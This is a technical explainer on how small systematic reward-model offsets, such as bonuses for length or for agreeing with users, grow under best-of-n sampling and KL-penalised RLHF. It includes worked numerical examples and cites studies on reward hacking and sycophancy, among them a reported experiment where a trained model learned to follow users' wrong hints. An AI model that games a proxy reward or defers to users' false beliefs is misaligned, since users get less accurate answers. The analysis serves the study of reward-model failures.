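# How small systematic reward offsets grow under best-of-n sampling and policy optimization

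## Reward models, score offsets and the ways of optimising against them

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is higher for better responses. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people cannot judge every response that a language model produces during training. They collect a limited set of human or AI judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to train the language model. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that RLHF became well known through ChatGPT and describes it as one of several stages in training a chatbot, alongside imitating example answers and practising on problems with checkable solutions.

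Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality it ought to measure, which they call the true reward. The two can differ by an offset, a consistent amount that the reward model adds to every response with some feature, such as length, agreement with the user or a particular word, beyond what the feature contributes to quality. A reward model with a small offset can still rank nearly every pair of responses correctly. But developers also optimise language models for high scores, often through several rounds of training, and the effect of a small bonus that always favours the same feature may not stay small.

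### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are trained on people's choices between responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful of two replies at every turn. For InstructGPT, the early OpenAI assistant introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses at once, and every pair in a ranking counted as a comparison.

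To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, hence the phrase "log-odds scale". Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability that the formula assigns to the labellers' choices.

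The scale is more than a convention. Bai and colleagues sorted held-out comparisons by score gap and checked how often the higher-scoring response was the one that the crowdworker had picked. For a reward model trained on helpfulness data alone, the results followed the formula closely; for one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model was slightly under-confident. So where the gap is small, human labels really are close to coin tosses. (The agreement holds for responses like those in the training data. It gets worse at the high scores that optimised models reach.)

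Reward models are usually judged by their ranking accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this measure counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, whether the two responses were nearly tied or far apart. Accuracy also has a ceiling well below 100%, because the labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and its reward models matched the labellers they had learned from in 72.4% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their researchers and their crowdworkers.

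### Ways of optimising against the score

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer, often rely on related techniques. Rejection sampling selects responses in a similar way, then fine-tunes the language model on them. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 3.

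The other methods change the language model itself. Researchers then speak of the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and of the reference policy, the model from which training starts. The standard goal is to maximise

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved: take responses that the new policy writes, and average the logarithm of how much more probable they are under the new policy than under the old one. The unit is the nat. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Notation varies here. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the inverse, so that a larger value in their formulas means more pressure.

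Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the classic algorithm for this goal. The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value network, estimates the expected score, and PPO makes the tokens that led to better-than-expected results more probable and the others less probable. PPO also clips each update, so once a token's probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, that token stops contributing to updates from the batch. In practice the KL penalty can be very light. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and since the divergence typically stayed under 100 nats, the penalty came to less than 0.1 points of reward. They suspected it was unnecessary. When the penalty is that weak, the length of the training run presumably limits how far the policy drifts.

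Two newer algorithms drop the value network and instead compare responses with each other. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. Each response gets an "advantage", a number that determines how hard training pushes its probability up or down. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the advantage is the response's score minus the average score of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that subtracting the group mean equals RLOO up to a constant factor, so the two advantages differ mainly in the division, which matters for offsets.

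Suppose that eight responses to a prompt are equally good and that one of them has a feature worth a bonus of 0.2. Its advantage is 0.2 under RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO. The GRPO advantage would still be about 2.6 if the bonus were 0.002, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the bonus. In real groups the responses also differ in true quality, which dilutes the effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a test in which removing this division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. Its explanation is that the division magnifies noise when true differences are small. Unlike random noise, an offset pushes in the same direction across prompts.

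Finally, developers can repeat the whole procedure, which is called iterated RLHF. In each new round, they have the latest policy write new responses, collect comparisons of those responses, train a new reward model and optimise again. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly for about five weeks, hoping to give the reward model better data on high-scoring responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) lists three choices developers face in each round: whether to keep the comparisons from earlier rounds, whether to combine the new reward model with older ones, and whether to restart from the original model or continue from the latest policy. Many rounds are now normal, and according to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude had gone through many of them by 2026.

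### Three kinds of offset

Write z for the favoured feature of a response and δ for the size of the offset. Then

proxy reward = true reward + δz

and what happens next depends on what sort of thing z is.

If every response to a prompt has the same z, the reward model adds the same constant to all their scores. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, so comparisons cannot reveal this constant. The InstructGPT team used this freedom to shift its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The constant doesn't change which candidate best-of-n selects, or which policy is best in KL-penalised training, where every policy gains the same average reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states in two lemmas that reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. RLOO and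 GRPO remove the constant when they subtract the average reward.

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores is harmless unless somebody compares scores across prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) covers this exception, and a worked example in Lambert shows how it could happen. Five prompts have four scored responses each, and the developer keeps the five best responses overall for fine-tuning. The fifth prompt's best response scores 0.6 and isn't selected. After adding 0.15 to all four of that prompt's scores, it is selected in place of a response from another prompt that scored 0.7, even though the responses themselves haven't changed.

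**A fixed bonus for a yes/no feature.** Here z is 1 if the response has the feature, such as opening with a compliment or endorsing what the user believes, and 0 if not. When responses to the same prompt differ in z, δ affects the comparison between them. Its effect is limited because a response can receive the bonus only once and the feature can appear in at most 100% of responses. If the model always or never produces the feature on a prompt, the bonus adds the same amount to every response and doesn't change their ranking. Shapira and colleagues quantify this for agreement with a user's false belief: the change in its frequency scales with p(1 − p), where p is the frequency before optimisation, and vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1.

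Some offsets are **a bonus per unit of a graded feature**, and length is the standard example. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a paper on a Chinese chatbot, reports that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers and that a reward model may over-weight these traits at the expense of content. If the reward model adds δ for each extra hundred words, an answer three hundred words longer gains 3δ, and one a thousand words longer gains 10δ. The bonus keeps growing with length unless the reward model stops rewarding extra words or response length is capped.

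Graded offsets also change rankings more than yes/no offsets do, because nearly any two responses differ in length, whereas most pairs match on whether they open with a compliment. If true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the offset adds 0.2 per standard deviation of a normally distributed feature unrelated to quality, about 6% of pairs change order. A yes/no bonus of 0.2 for an uncommon feature reorders far fewer pairs, so it is harder to detect.

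### A standing example

As a numerical example of that harder case, suppose true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 on the log-odds scale. Suppose also that 10% of the language model's responses have a yes/no feature unrelated to quality, and that the reward model gives those responses a bonus of δ = 0.2 but is otherwise perfect. When a response with the feature and one without it have equal true reward, the bonus raises the predicted probability that the one with the feature is preferred from 50% to 55%.

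A standard deviation of 1 is a realistic spread. With it, a flawless reward model would match 72.5% of noisy labels, almost exactly what the InstructGPT reward models achieved. Two labellers judging independently would agree 64% of the time, close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues found. InstructGPT's own labellers agreed more often, so the example is, if anything, slightly noisier than their labels.

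Now draw two responses at random and ask when the bonus reverses their order, an event called a ranking flip.

1. The bonus matters only if exactly one of the two has the feature. The chance of such a mixed pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. In the other 82% it goes to both responses or to neither.

2. In a mixed pair, the order flips only if the response with the feature is truly worse, and worse by less than 0.2. The difference between two independent true rewards has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The chance that it falls in the strip between −0.2 and 0 is about 5.6%.

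3. Together, 0.18 × 0.056 gives about 0.010. So 1.0% of all pairs flip.

The reward model therefore agrees with the true order on 99% of pairs. Its measured accuracy falls by much less than one percentage point, because the flipped pairs are all near-ties. Their true gaps lie between 0 and 0.2 and average about 0.1. At a gap of 0.1, the Bradley-Terry formula has labellers choosing the better response only 52.5% of the time, so a perfect reward model would match the label 52.5% of the time and the offset one 47.5%. Losing 5 points on 1.0% of the pairs lowers overall accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Rounding makes the drop look larger, from 72.5% to about 72.4%.

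Other offsets in the same setting give the following:

| Offset δ | Prediction in a true tie | Pairs that flip | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.0% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.5% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 4.7% | 1.1 |

For small offsets, the number of flips grows in proportion to δ, but the loss of accuracy grows with its square, because a larger offset flips more pairs and also flips pairs with a clearer preference. This makes a small offset practically undetectable. The InstructGPT team reported its 72.4% accuracy with a margin of ±0.4 points, which is eight times the whole effect at δ = 0.2. Even comparing the reward model with an offset-free copy on the same pairs would require around 160,000 labelled pairs before the difference reached two standard errors. Data cleaning can hide the offset further. Bai and colleagues kept only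 comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it probably also removes many of the near-ties where an offset would show.

An offset that causes few ranking errors can still have a large effect under optimisation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, and that any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough for later optimisation. This is certainly right for best-of-n. An offset is not an increasing transformation, but here it misorders only 1% of pairs, all of them near-ties, and each wrong choice loses less than 0.2 of true reward. However, ranking accuracy is measured on random pairs from the original language model, while optimisation favours the highest scores and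 keeps adding up the same small advantage. With β = 0.1, for instance, the optimal policy in this example shows the feature in about 45% of its responses instead of 10%.

### Two questions to keep apart

That last figure does not measure harm. If the feature is a friendly opening phrase and the answers after it are as good as before, the user has lost nothing. Assessing an offset therefore requires measuring both distortion, which is how much the frequency of the feature grows, and the true reward lost compared with the same amount of optimisation without the offset.

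The frequency of a feature and the quality of responses have to be measured separately. A feature can go from rare to nearly universal with almost no loss of quality. Quality can also collapse without the monitored feature becoming more common, if the reward model wildly overrates a few odd responses and the policy learns to produce them. The extreme form of this collapse is overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

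Evidence of distortion is much easier to get than evidence of lost quality, because the two are measured differently. Distortion can be measured by counting how many responses are longer, flatter the user or contain the favoured word. Measuring lost quality requires a judge who does not share the offset, and such judges are harder to find. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised against one and checked the result with the other. The two scores agreed at first and then diverged, which is good evidence of overfitting to the first reward model. But both halves came from the same crowdworkers. If those crowdworkers shared a weakness for some feature, both reward models would have learned it, and the second would have kept scoring it highly. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models' failures may be correlated. Fresh human comparisons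 avoid errors specific to the reward model, but they still reflect the labellers' tastes and are slow and expensive to collect.

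## Theory of best-of-n: how choosing the top score raises a favoured feature

Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, so its effect on a favoured feature is unusually easy to calculate. The calculation is exact and doesn't require knowing how the reward model produces its scores.

### The covariance identity

For a single prompt, each possible response has a score quantile u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. A response at the 90th percentile has u = 0.9. We assume for now that no two responses tie.

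Suppose the first of the n draws has quantile u. It wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). The same goes for a response in any of the n positions, so best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by

n × u^(n−1)

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times more common. At n = 16, a response at the top of the score distribution becomes 16 times more common, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times rarer.

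The feature's new frequency is the average of z × n × u^(n−1) over the reference policy's responses, where z is 1 for responses with the feature and 0 for the rest. Quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, so u^(n−1) averages 1/n. The old frequency, the average of z, therefore equals n × average(z) × average(u^(n−1)). Subtracting the old frequency from the new one gives

change in frequency = n × Cov(z, u^(n−1))

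where the covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Shapira and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 3. They point out that it describes best-of-n exactly, whereas the matching formula for KL-penalised training assumes that training reaches the ideal policy.

For a yes/no feature with starting frequency p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average of u^(n−1) over responses with the feature and the average over responses without it. The feature becomes more common if responses with it have the higher average. At n = 2, the difference is between the two groups' average quantiles. By n = 64, it depends almost entirely on top scores, since u^63 exceeds one half only in the top 1.1% of responses.

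The direction of the change can therefore depend on n. Suppose responses with some feature score 0.2 lower on average, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. If 10% of responses have the feature, best-of-2 lowers its frequency to 9.1%, but best-of-1,000 raises it above 20%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly compares the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers. It finds that when scores are normally distributed, true performance can deteriorate at large n if the incorrect answers' scores vary widely. A pure offset can't cause this kind of reversal, because it raises the score of every response with the feature by the same amount.

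### Only the order of the scores matters

The scores enter the identity only through their quantiles, so an offset matters only if it changes the order of some responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove the limiting case: a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever the sizes of its scores. The proof is short. Such a reward model and the true reward pick the same winner from any set of candidates, and no other choice from that set could have a higher true reward. If the true rewards of a prompt's responses are always at least 0.5 apart, a bonus of 0.2 does nothing, whether n is 4 or 4 million. (Razin and colleagues show that policy training is different, because the sizes of the gaps affect how fast the policy learns.)

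Even a tiny bonus can make a feature much more common when responses tie exactly in true quality. Suppose that answers are either correct or incorrect, that half are correct, and that 10% of each kind have the feature. Suppose also that the reward model is perfect except for a tiny bonus for the feature. Each draw has a 5% chance of being correct and having the feature, and best-of-n returns such a response whenever it finds one. The feature's frequency rises from 10% to 56% at n = 16 and 96% at n = 64, while the share of correct answers is the same as it would be without the bonus. The size of the bonus does not matter as long as it is smaller than the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers.

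This is consistent with Razin and colleagues, whose definition of perfect accuracy requires equal scores for equally good responses, so breaking a tie counts as an error. A benchmark made up only of clear preferences would not detect this error. Real reward models also give equally good responses slightly different scores for other reasons, and this variation weakens the effect. The effect then depends on the size of the bonus relative to the spread of scores among equally good responses.

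### Why rare flips still matter

In the standing example, the bonus of 0.2 changes which response scores higher in 1.0% of random pairs. Best-of-2 selects the higher-scoring response from each pair, so in 1.0% of cases the bonus makes it select a response with the feature instead of one without it. This raises the feature's frequency among selected responses from 10% to 11.0%.

A similar argument works for any n. The offset doesn't reorder the responses with the feature among themselves, or those without it. It can change the winner only by replacing a response without the feature with a worse one that has it. The feature's frequency among selected responses therefore rises by the share of selections that the offset changes.

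That share grows with n because the best candidates are close together. About 63% of selected responses come from the top 1/n of the score distribution. At n = 64, 47% come from the top 1%, which *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) rounds to half. In the standing example, two random responses differ in true reward by 1.13 on average, while the best two out of 64 differ by about 0.38. A bonus of 0.2 is less than a fifth of the average gap between random responses but about half the gap between the best two. At n = 64, it changes the winner in 4.9% of cases, nearly five times the pairwise flip rate.

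Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a worst-case limit on this kind of growth. They compare the selected response with a random one from the reference policy and measure how often the proxy and true rewards rank the two differently. Since best-of-n raises no response's probability more than n-fold, this disagreement rate can grow at most n-fold. A disagreement rate of 1% on random pairs could become 16% at n = 16. They also prove that, in the worst case, no other method of choosing among samples does much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

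Reaching this limit would require errors concentrated in the responses that best-of-n favours. The offset in the standing example falls far short of the limit. At n = 64, the two rewards disagree on only about 0.2% of comparisons between a selected and a random response, down from 1.0% at the start, because the selected response is usually so much better that a bonus of 0.2 cannot change the result. Nearly all the extra errors occur in comparisons between the top candidates. They would barely affect a win rate against the reference policy, but they would show up in a count of how often the feature appears.

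### What one more sample adds

The same reasoning applies to true quality. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at score quantile u. Then

average true reward under best-of-n = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. If Q(u) instead stands for the share of responses at quantile u that have the feature, the integral gives the feature's new frequency. Gui and colleagues use the formula to work out the value of one more sample:

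gain from sample n + 1 = ∫ u^n × (1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra sample changes the result only if it scores higher than the current best. The gain is then the change in Q from the current best's quantile to the new sample's. The chance that the best of n samples falls below quantile u and the new sample falls above it is u^n × (1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). For n = 64 this is about 0.985, so the expected gain from a 65th sample depends mainly on how Q changes around the 98th and 99th percentiles.

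Gui and colleagues deduce from this that the best-of-n curve cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q keeps rising up to the highest scores, drawing more samples never reduces average quality. The running example meets this condition. A response with score s has an expected true reward of s minus 0.2 times the probability that it has the feature. That probability rises with s, but the deduction never grows by more than 0.01 per unit of score. A larger n therefore always improves true quality in this example, even though it also makes the feature more common. Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution can behave quite differently.

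Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the same treatment of quantiles in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state that, for any bounded true reward, average quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. This is too strong, as an example shows. Suppose that true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. Average quality is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and almost 1 at n = 10,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The result of Gui and colleagues allows for this, because Q itself changes direction several times in this example. In practice, neither a decline nor a steady improvement in quality as n grows proves that the trend will continue at larger n.

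Gui and colleagues make the second warning precise in a lemma on "invisible tails". Take two reward models whose Q curves are identical except in the top ε of scores. Their average true rewards under best-of-n differ by at most

(range of true reward) × (1 − (1 − ε)^n)

which is never more than n × ε times the range. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores can change average quality by at most 1.6% of the range at n = 16, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. Testing with a few dozen samples per prompt can therefore miss such a fault entirely. A constant offset is easier to find in this respect, since it affects comparisons at every score level and its effect is already present at n = 2.

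### The standing example in numbers

How much more common does the feature become? In the standing example, scores without the feature are normally distributed around 0, and scores with it around δ, both with standard deviation 1. At a given score t, the relative frequency of the two kinds depends on the ratio of their bell curves:

e^(−(t − δ)²/2) / e^(−t²/2) = e^(δt − δ²/2)

This ratio is the odds multiplier at score t. A feature that starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The best of 16 responses typically scores about 1.8. At that score, the multiplier for δ = 0.2 is about 1.4, which raises the odds to 1.4 to 9 and the frequency to a little over 13%. Averaging over the winner's possible scores gives 13.5%. The table also covers larger offsets and gives the KL divergence, all for the same 10% starting frequency.

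| n | KL divergence (nats) | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 13.5% | 20% | 34% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 14.9% | 25% | 48% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 17.4% | 35% | 71% |

For the small offset, growth is slow because the multiplier depends on the winner's score, and the highest of n draws from a normal distribution rises only roughly in line with √(2 ln n). Going from 16 to 1,024 samples takes 64 times as much computation and raises the feature's frequency by about four percentage points. Doubling the feature's odds takes about 3,000 samples per prompt. In the same example, KL-penalised training with β = 0.1 brings the feature's frequency to about 45%, and best-of-n would need around 10^23 samples to match that.

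So best-of-n only weakly amplifies a small offset at the values of n that developers can use in practice. If the offset is as large as the spread of true quality, most of the selected responses will have the feature once n reaches somewhere between 64 and 1,024. But an offset that large also lowers ranking accuracy by over a percentage point, so a careful evaluation has some chance of detecting it.

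These figures assume that true rewards are normally distributed and that the feature is unrelated to quality. If very high true rewards were more common than under a normal distribution, the winner's score would rise faster with n, but the multiplier would grow less, because the gaps between the best candidates would no longer shrink. With a Laplace distribution of the same standard deviation, whose tails fall off exponentially, the multiplier for δ = 0.2 levels off at about 1.33 and the feature's frequency at about 13%. With heavier power-law tails, the multiplier eventually falls back towards 1. If good responses tended to have the feature, its frequency would rise even without an offset, and only the excess would be due to the reward model's offset.

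### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

The KL divergences in the table come from a formula that researchers often use to put best-of-n and policy training on a common scale. Averaging the logarithm of n × u^(n−1) over the selected responses gives ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Among selected responses ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation assumes that every response is very unlikely, which is reasonable for long answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general an upper bound. This bound can be far too high for short answers. If the highest-scoring answer to a prompt already has a probability of 10%, selection can make it at most ten times as likely, so the true divergence cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The formula gives a value above that limit at n = 27 and keeps rising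 as n grows.

Even where it is accurate, the KL divergence is a poor measure of distortion. At n = 1,024 and δ = 0.2, the change in the feature's frequency accounts for about 0.025 of the 5.93 nats, and almost all the rest comes from selecting better responses.

### Verifiers that only accept or reject

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the graded score with a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. Best-of-n then returns an accepted answer at random, if there is one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that the verifier's two kinds of error have very different effects. Let p be the share of answers that are correct and α the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts. If it accepts every correct answer, then as n grows, the chance of returning a correct one approaches

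p / (p + (1 − p)α)

which is simply the share of accepted answers that are correct. With p = 30% and α = 10%, this ceiling is 81%, and no amount of sampling can raise it. Rejecting correct answers is less serious if the verifier never accepts incorrect ones. Suppose that it rejects half of the correct answers. It still accepts at least one with probability 93% at n = 16 and 99% at n = 32, and accuracy approaches 100%.

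False negatives lower the ceiling when the verifier also accepts some incorrect answers. If a verifier accepts 10% of incorrect answers, rejecting half of the correct ones lowers its ceiling from 81% to 68%, because correct answers make up a smaller share of those it accepts. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only delay convergence, but their theorem treats false positives and false negatives separately.

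The ceiling has little effect when n is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false positives lower the success rate by at most n times the false-positive rate. If the verifier accepts one in a thousand incorrect answers, the success rate at n = 16 falls by at most 1.6 percentage points.

A yes/no verifier also limits how far an offset can raise a feature's frequency. Suppose that, in the standing example, a verifier accepts every response with a proxy reward above 1. It accepts 21.2% of responses with the feature and 15.9% of those without. As n grows, the odds multiplier approaches the ratio of these rates, about 1.3, and the feature's frequency levels off at 12.9%. With graded scores, the frequency would keep rising because each new sample might have a higher score.

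Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-n that has the same advantage. It picks at random from the top 1/M of the samples, where M is a fixed number, instead of returning the single best response. They prove that drawing more samples then doesn't make reward hacking worse. With M = 64, the feature in the standing example stays at about 15%, however many responses the developer draws.

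## Theory of policy optimisation: how training multiplies a favoured feature's odds

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was, but policy optimisation has no such limit. Policy optimisation also depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas best-of-n uses only their order, so a bonus that changes no ranking can still change the trained policy a great deal.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

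The standard training goal is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For any single prompt, the policy that maximises it has a simple form:

optimal probability = reference probability × e^(proxy reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(proxy reward / β) over the reference policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve this formula for the proxy reward and substitute the result into the training goal. The goal becomes

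β × ln Z − β × KL(policy, optimal policy)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only for the optimal policy.

Now split the responses into those with the favoured feature and those without. An offset δ multiplies the weight of every response in the first group by e^(δ/β) and leaves the second group alone. Therefore

odds of the feature = odds it would have without the offset × e^(δ/β)

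This is exact for any distribution of quality if every response with the feature gets the same bonus. In the running example, the feature is unrelated to quality, so without the offset its odds would stay at 1 to 9. With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.2, the multiplier is e, about 2.7, and the feature's frequency rises from 10% to 23%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 7.4 and the frequency is 45%. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is 55 and the frequency is 86%. If a second round of training uses this policy as its reference and the offset is still there, the offset multiplies the odds again.

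The optimal policy multiplies a feature's odds by the odds that labellers prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. A light penalty means a small β and a high power, so it turns a slight preference into a strong habit. With an offset of 0.2, labellers choose a response with the feature over an equally good one without it at odds of 1.22 to 1 (the 55% of the standing example). At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the feature's odds by the same 1.22. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.22 to the tenth power, or about 7.4.

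At a given β, as in best-of-n, the offset changes only the proportion of responses with the feature. If responses with and without the feature are equally good on average after optimisation, as in the running example, the offset does not reduce true reward, even when 86% of responses have the feature. If responses with the feature are worse, the loss in true reward is the increase in the feature's frequency times the gap in average quality between the two groups.

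### Score gaps matter even when ranks do not change

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely at the start. Response B lacks the favoured feature and scores 1.0, while response C has it and scores 1.1. Both scores are correct. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of producing C rather than B are e^1, or about 2.7 to 1. If the reward model adds an offset of 0.4 to C, raising its score to 1.5, the odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1.

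C ranks first with or without the offset, so ranking accuracy on this pair is perfect in both cases, and best-of-n returns the same response from any set of candidates. But with the offset, the trained policy writes B in fewer than 1% of its answers, down from 27% without it. Average true reward rises slightly, from 1.07 to 1.10, because C is the better response. The user loses variety, and the developer gets a policy that shows the feature far more often than its true merit justifies.

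An increasing transformation of the true reward preserves the best response, but for any β above zero it generally changes the optimal policy, so Sun's argument that any such transformation is good enough needs qualifying here. Doubling all the scores, for example, has the same effect as halving β. An offset of 0.2 therefore means little without knowing β and the scale of the scores. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly normalise scores to make reward models comparable. If a developer divides all scores by 3, an offset of 0.6 on the original scale enters training as 0.2.

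### The covariance theorem and features that accompany quality

Shapira and colleagues state the effect of training on any feature as a covariance, just as they do for best-of-n. Their theorem reads

change in frequency = Cov(z, e^(proxy reward / β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large compared with the differences between scores, e^(proxy reward / β) is nearly a straight line and the expression reduces to

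change in frequency ≈ p(1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it) / β

In this regime, a developer can predict the direction of the change from two averages. In the running example, the approximation gives 11.8% at β = 1, where the exact value is 11.9%. At β = 0.1, it gives 28% instead of the exact 45% because it leaves out compounding.

Under strong optimisation, average scores can even predict the wrong direction of change. In the earlier example, responses with the feature score 0.2 lower on average but have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. The exponential weights high scores so heavily that, as β falls, the wider spread eventually outweighs the lower average. If scores are normally distributed, the feature becomes rarer when β is above 1.1 and more common when β is below it. At β = 0.5, its frequency rises from 10% to 15%. Shapira and colleagues give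 a similar counterexample, in which rare, very high-scoring sycophantic responses reverse the direction of the shift.

As under best-of-n, a feature that accompanies quality becomes more common even without an offset. If responses with the feature are truly better by 0.2 on average, and scores are equally spread among responses with and without it, a flawless reward model produces the same growth computed above, from 10% to 45% at β = 0.1.

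Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call features that grow in this way hitchhikers. They show that the change in a feature's frequency over one training step equals the covariance between the feature and the factor by which that step multiplies each response's probability. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The two theorems of Shapira and colleagues are special cases in which the factor is n × u^(n−1) for best-of-n and e^(proxy reward / β) / Z for the optimal policy.

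In their simplest simulation, a policy chose among 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. Reward depended only on a hidden quality, and the researchers varied how strongly a feature correlated with that quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the feature became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested the trained models with wrong hints. One of three models trained at 50%, and two of three at each of 75% and 90%, followed almost every wrong hint. Training at 10% and 25% had hardly any effect. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so following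 it would have brought no advantage in training.

Three runs per setting on a half-billion-parameter model are a small sample, and results vary widely between runs. The Price equation holds for any reweighting of responses, so the close match that Soubki and colleagues report between it and the measured changes mainly confirms that they estimated the terms well. They describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes, not forecasting them. The hint experiment is still informative because the policy learned to defer to users who were wrong even though the reward contained no error.

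### Training and best-of-n at the same KL divergence

How much of the difference between the two methods is due to the method, and how much to the distance travelled? If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the exponential weighting shifts their average up by 1/β and leaves their spread unchanged. The KL divergence of that shift is 1/(2β²), so 1/β equals √(2 × KL), and the odds multiplier is

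e^(δ × √(2 × KL))

For best-of-n with large n, the winner's score is roughly √(2 ln n) and the KL divergence is roughly ln n. Since the multiplier at score t is about e^(δt) for a small offset, best-of-n follows approximately the same formula as KL-penalised training. At 5.93 nats, the divergence of best-of-1,024, the feature in the standing example rises to 17.4% under best-of-n and 18.1% under KL-penalised training, which are equal for practical purposes.

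The two methods differ mainly in how far they usually move from the starting policy. The table shows the optimal policy in the running example and how many samples best-of-n would need to reach the same KL divergence.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Odds multiplier | Feature's frequency | Samples for the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 14% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 2.7 | 23% | about 800,000 |
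| 0.1 | 50 | 7.4 | 45% | about 10^22 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 55 | 86% | about 10^87 |

According to the formula, a policy that had moved 100 nats in the most efficient way would show the feature in about 65% of its responses. That distance is roughly the upper end of what Bai and colleagues usually saw in PPO training.

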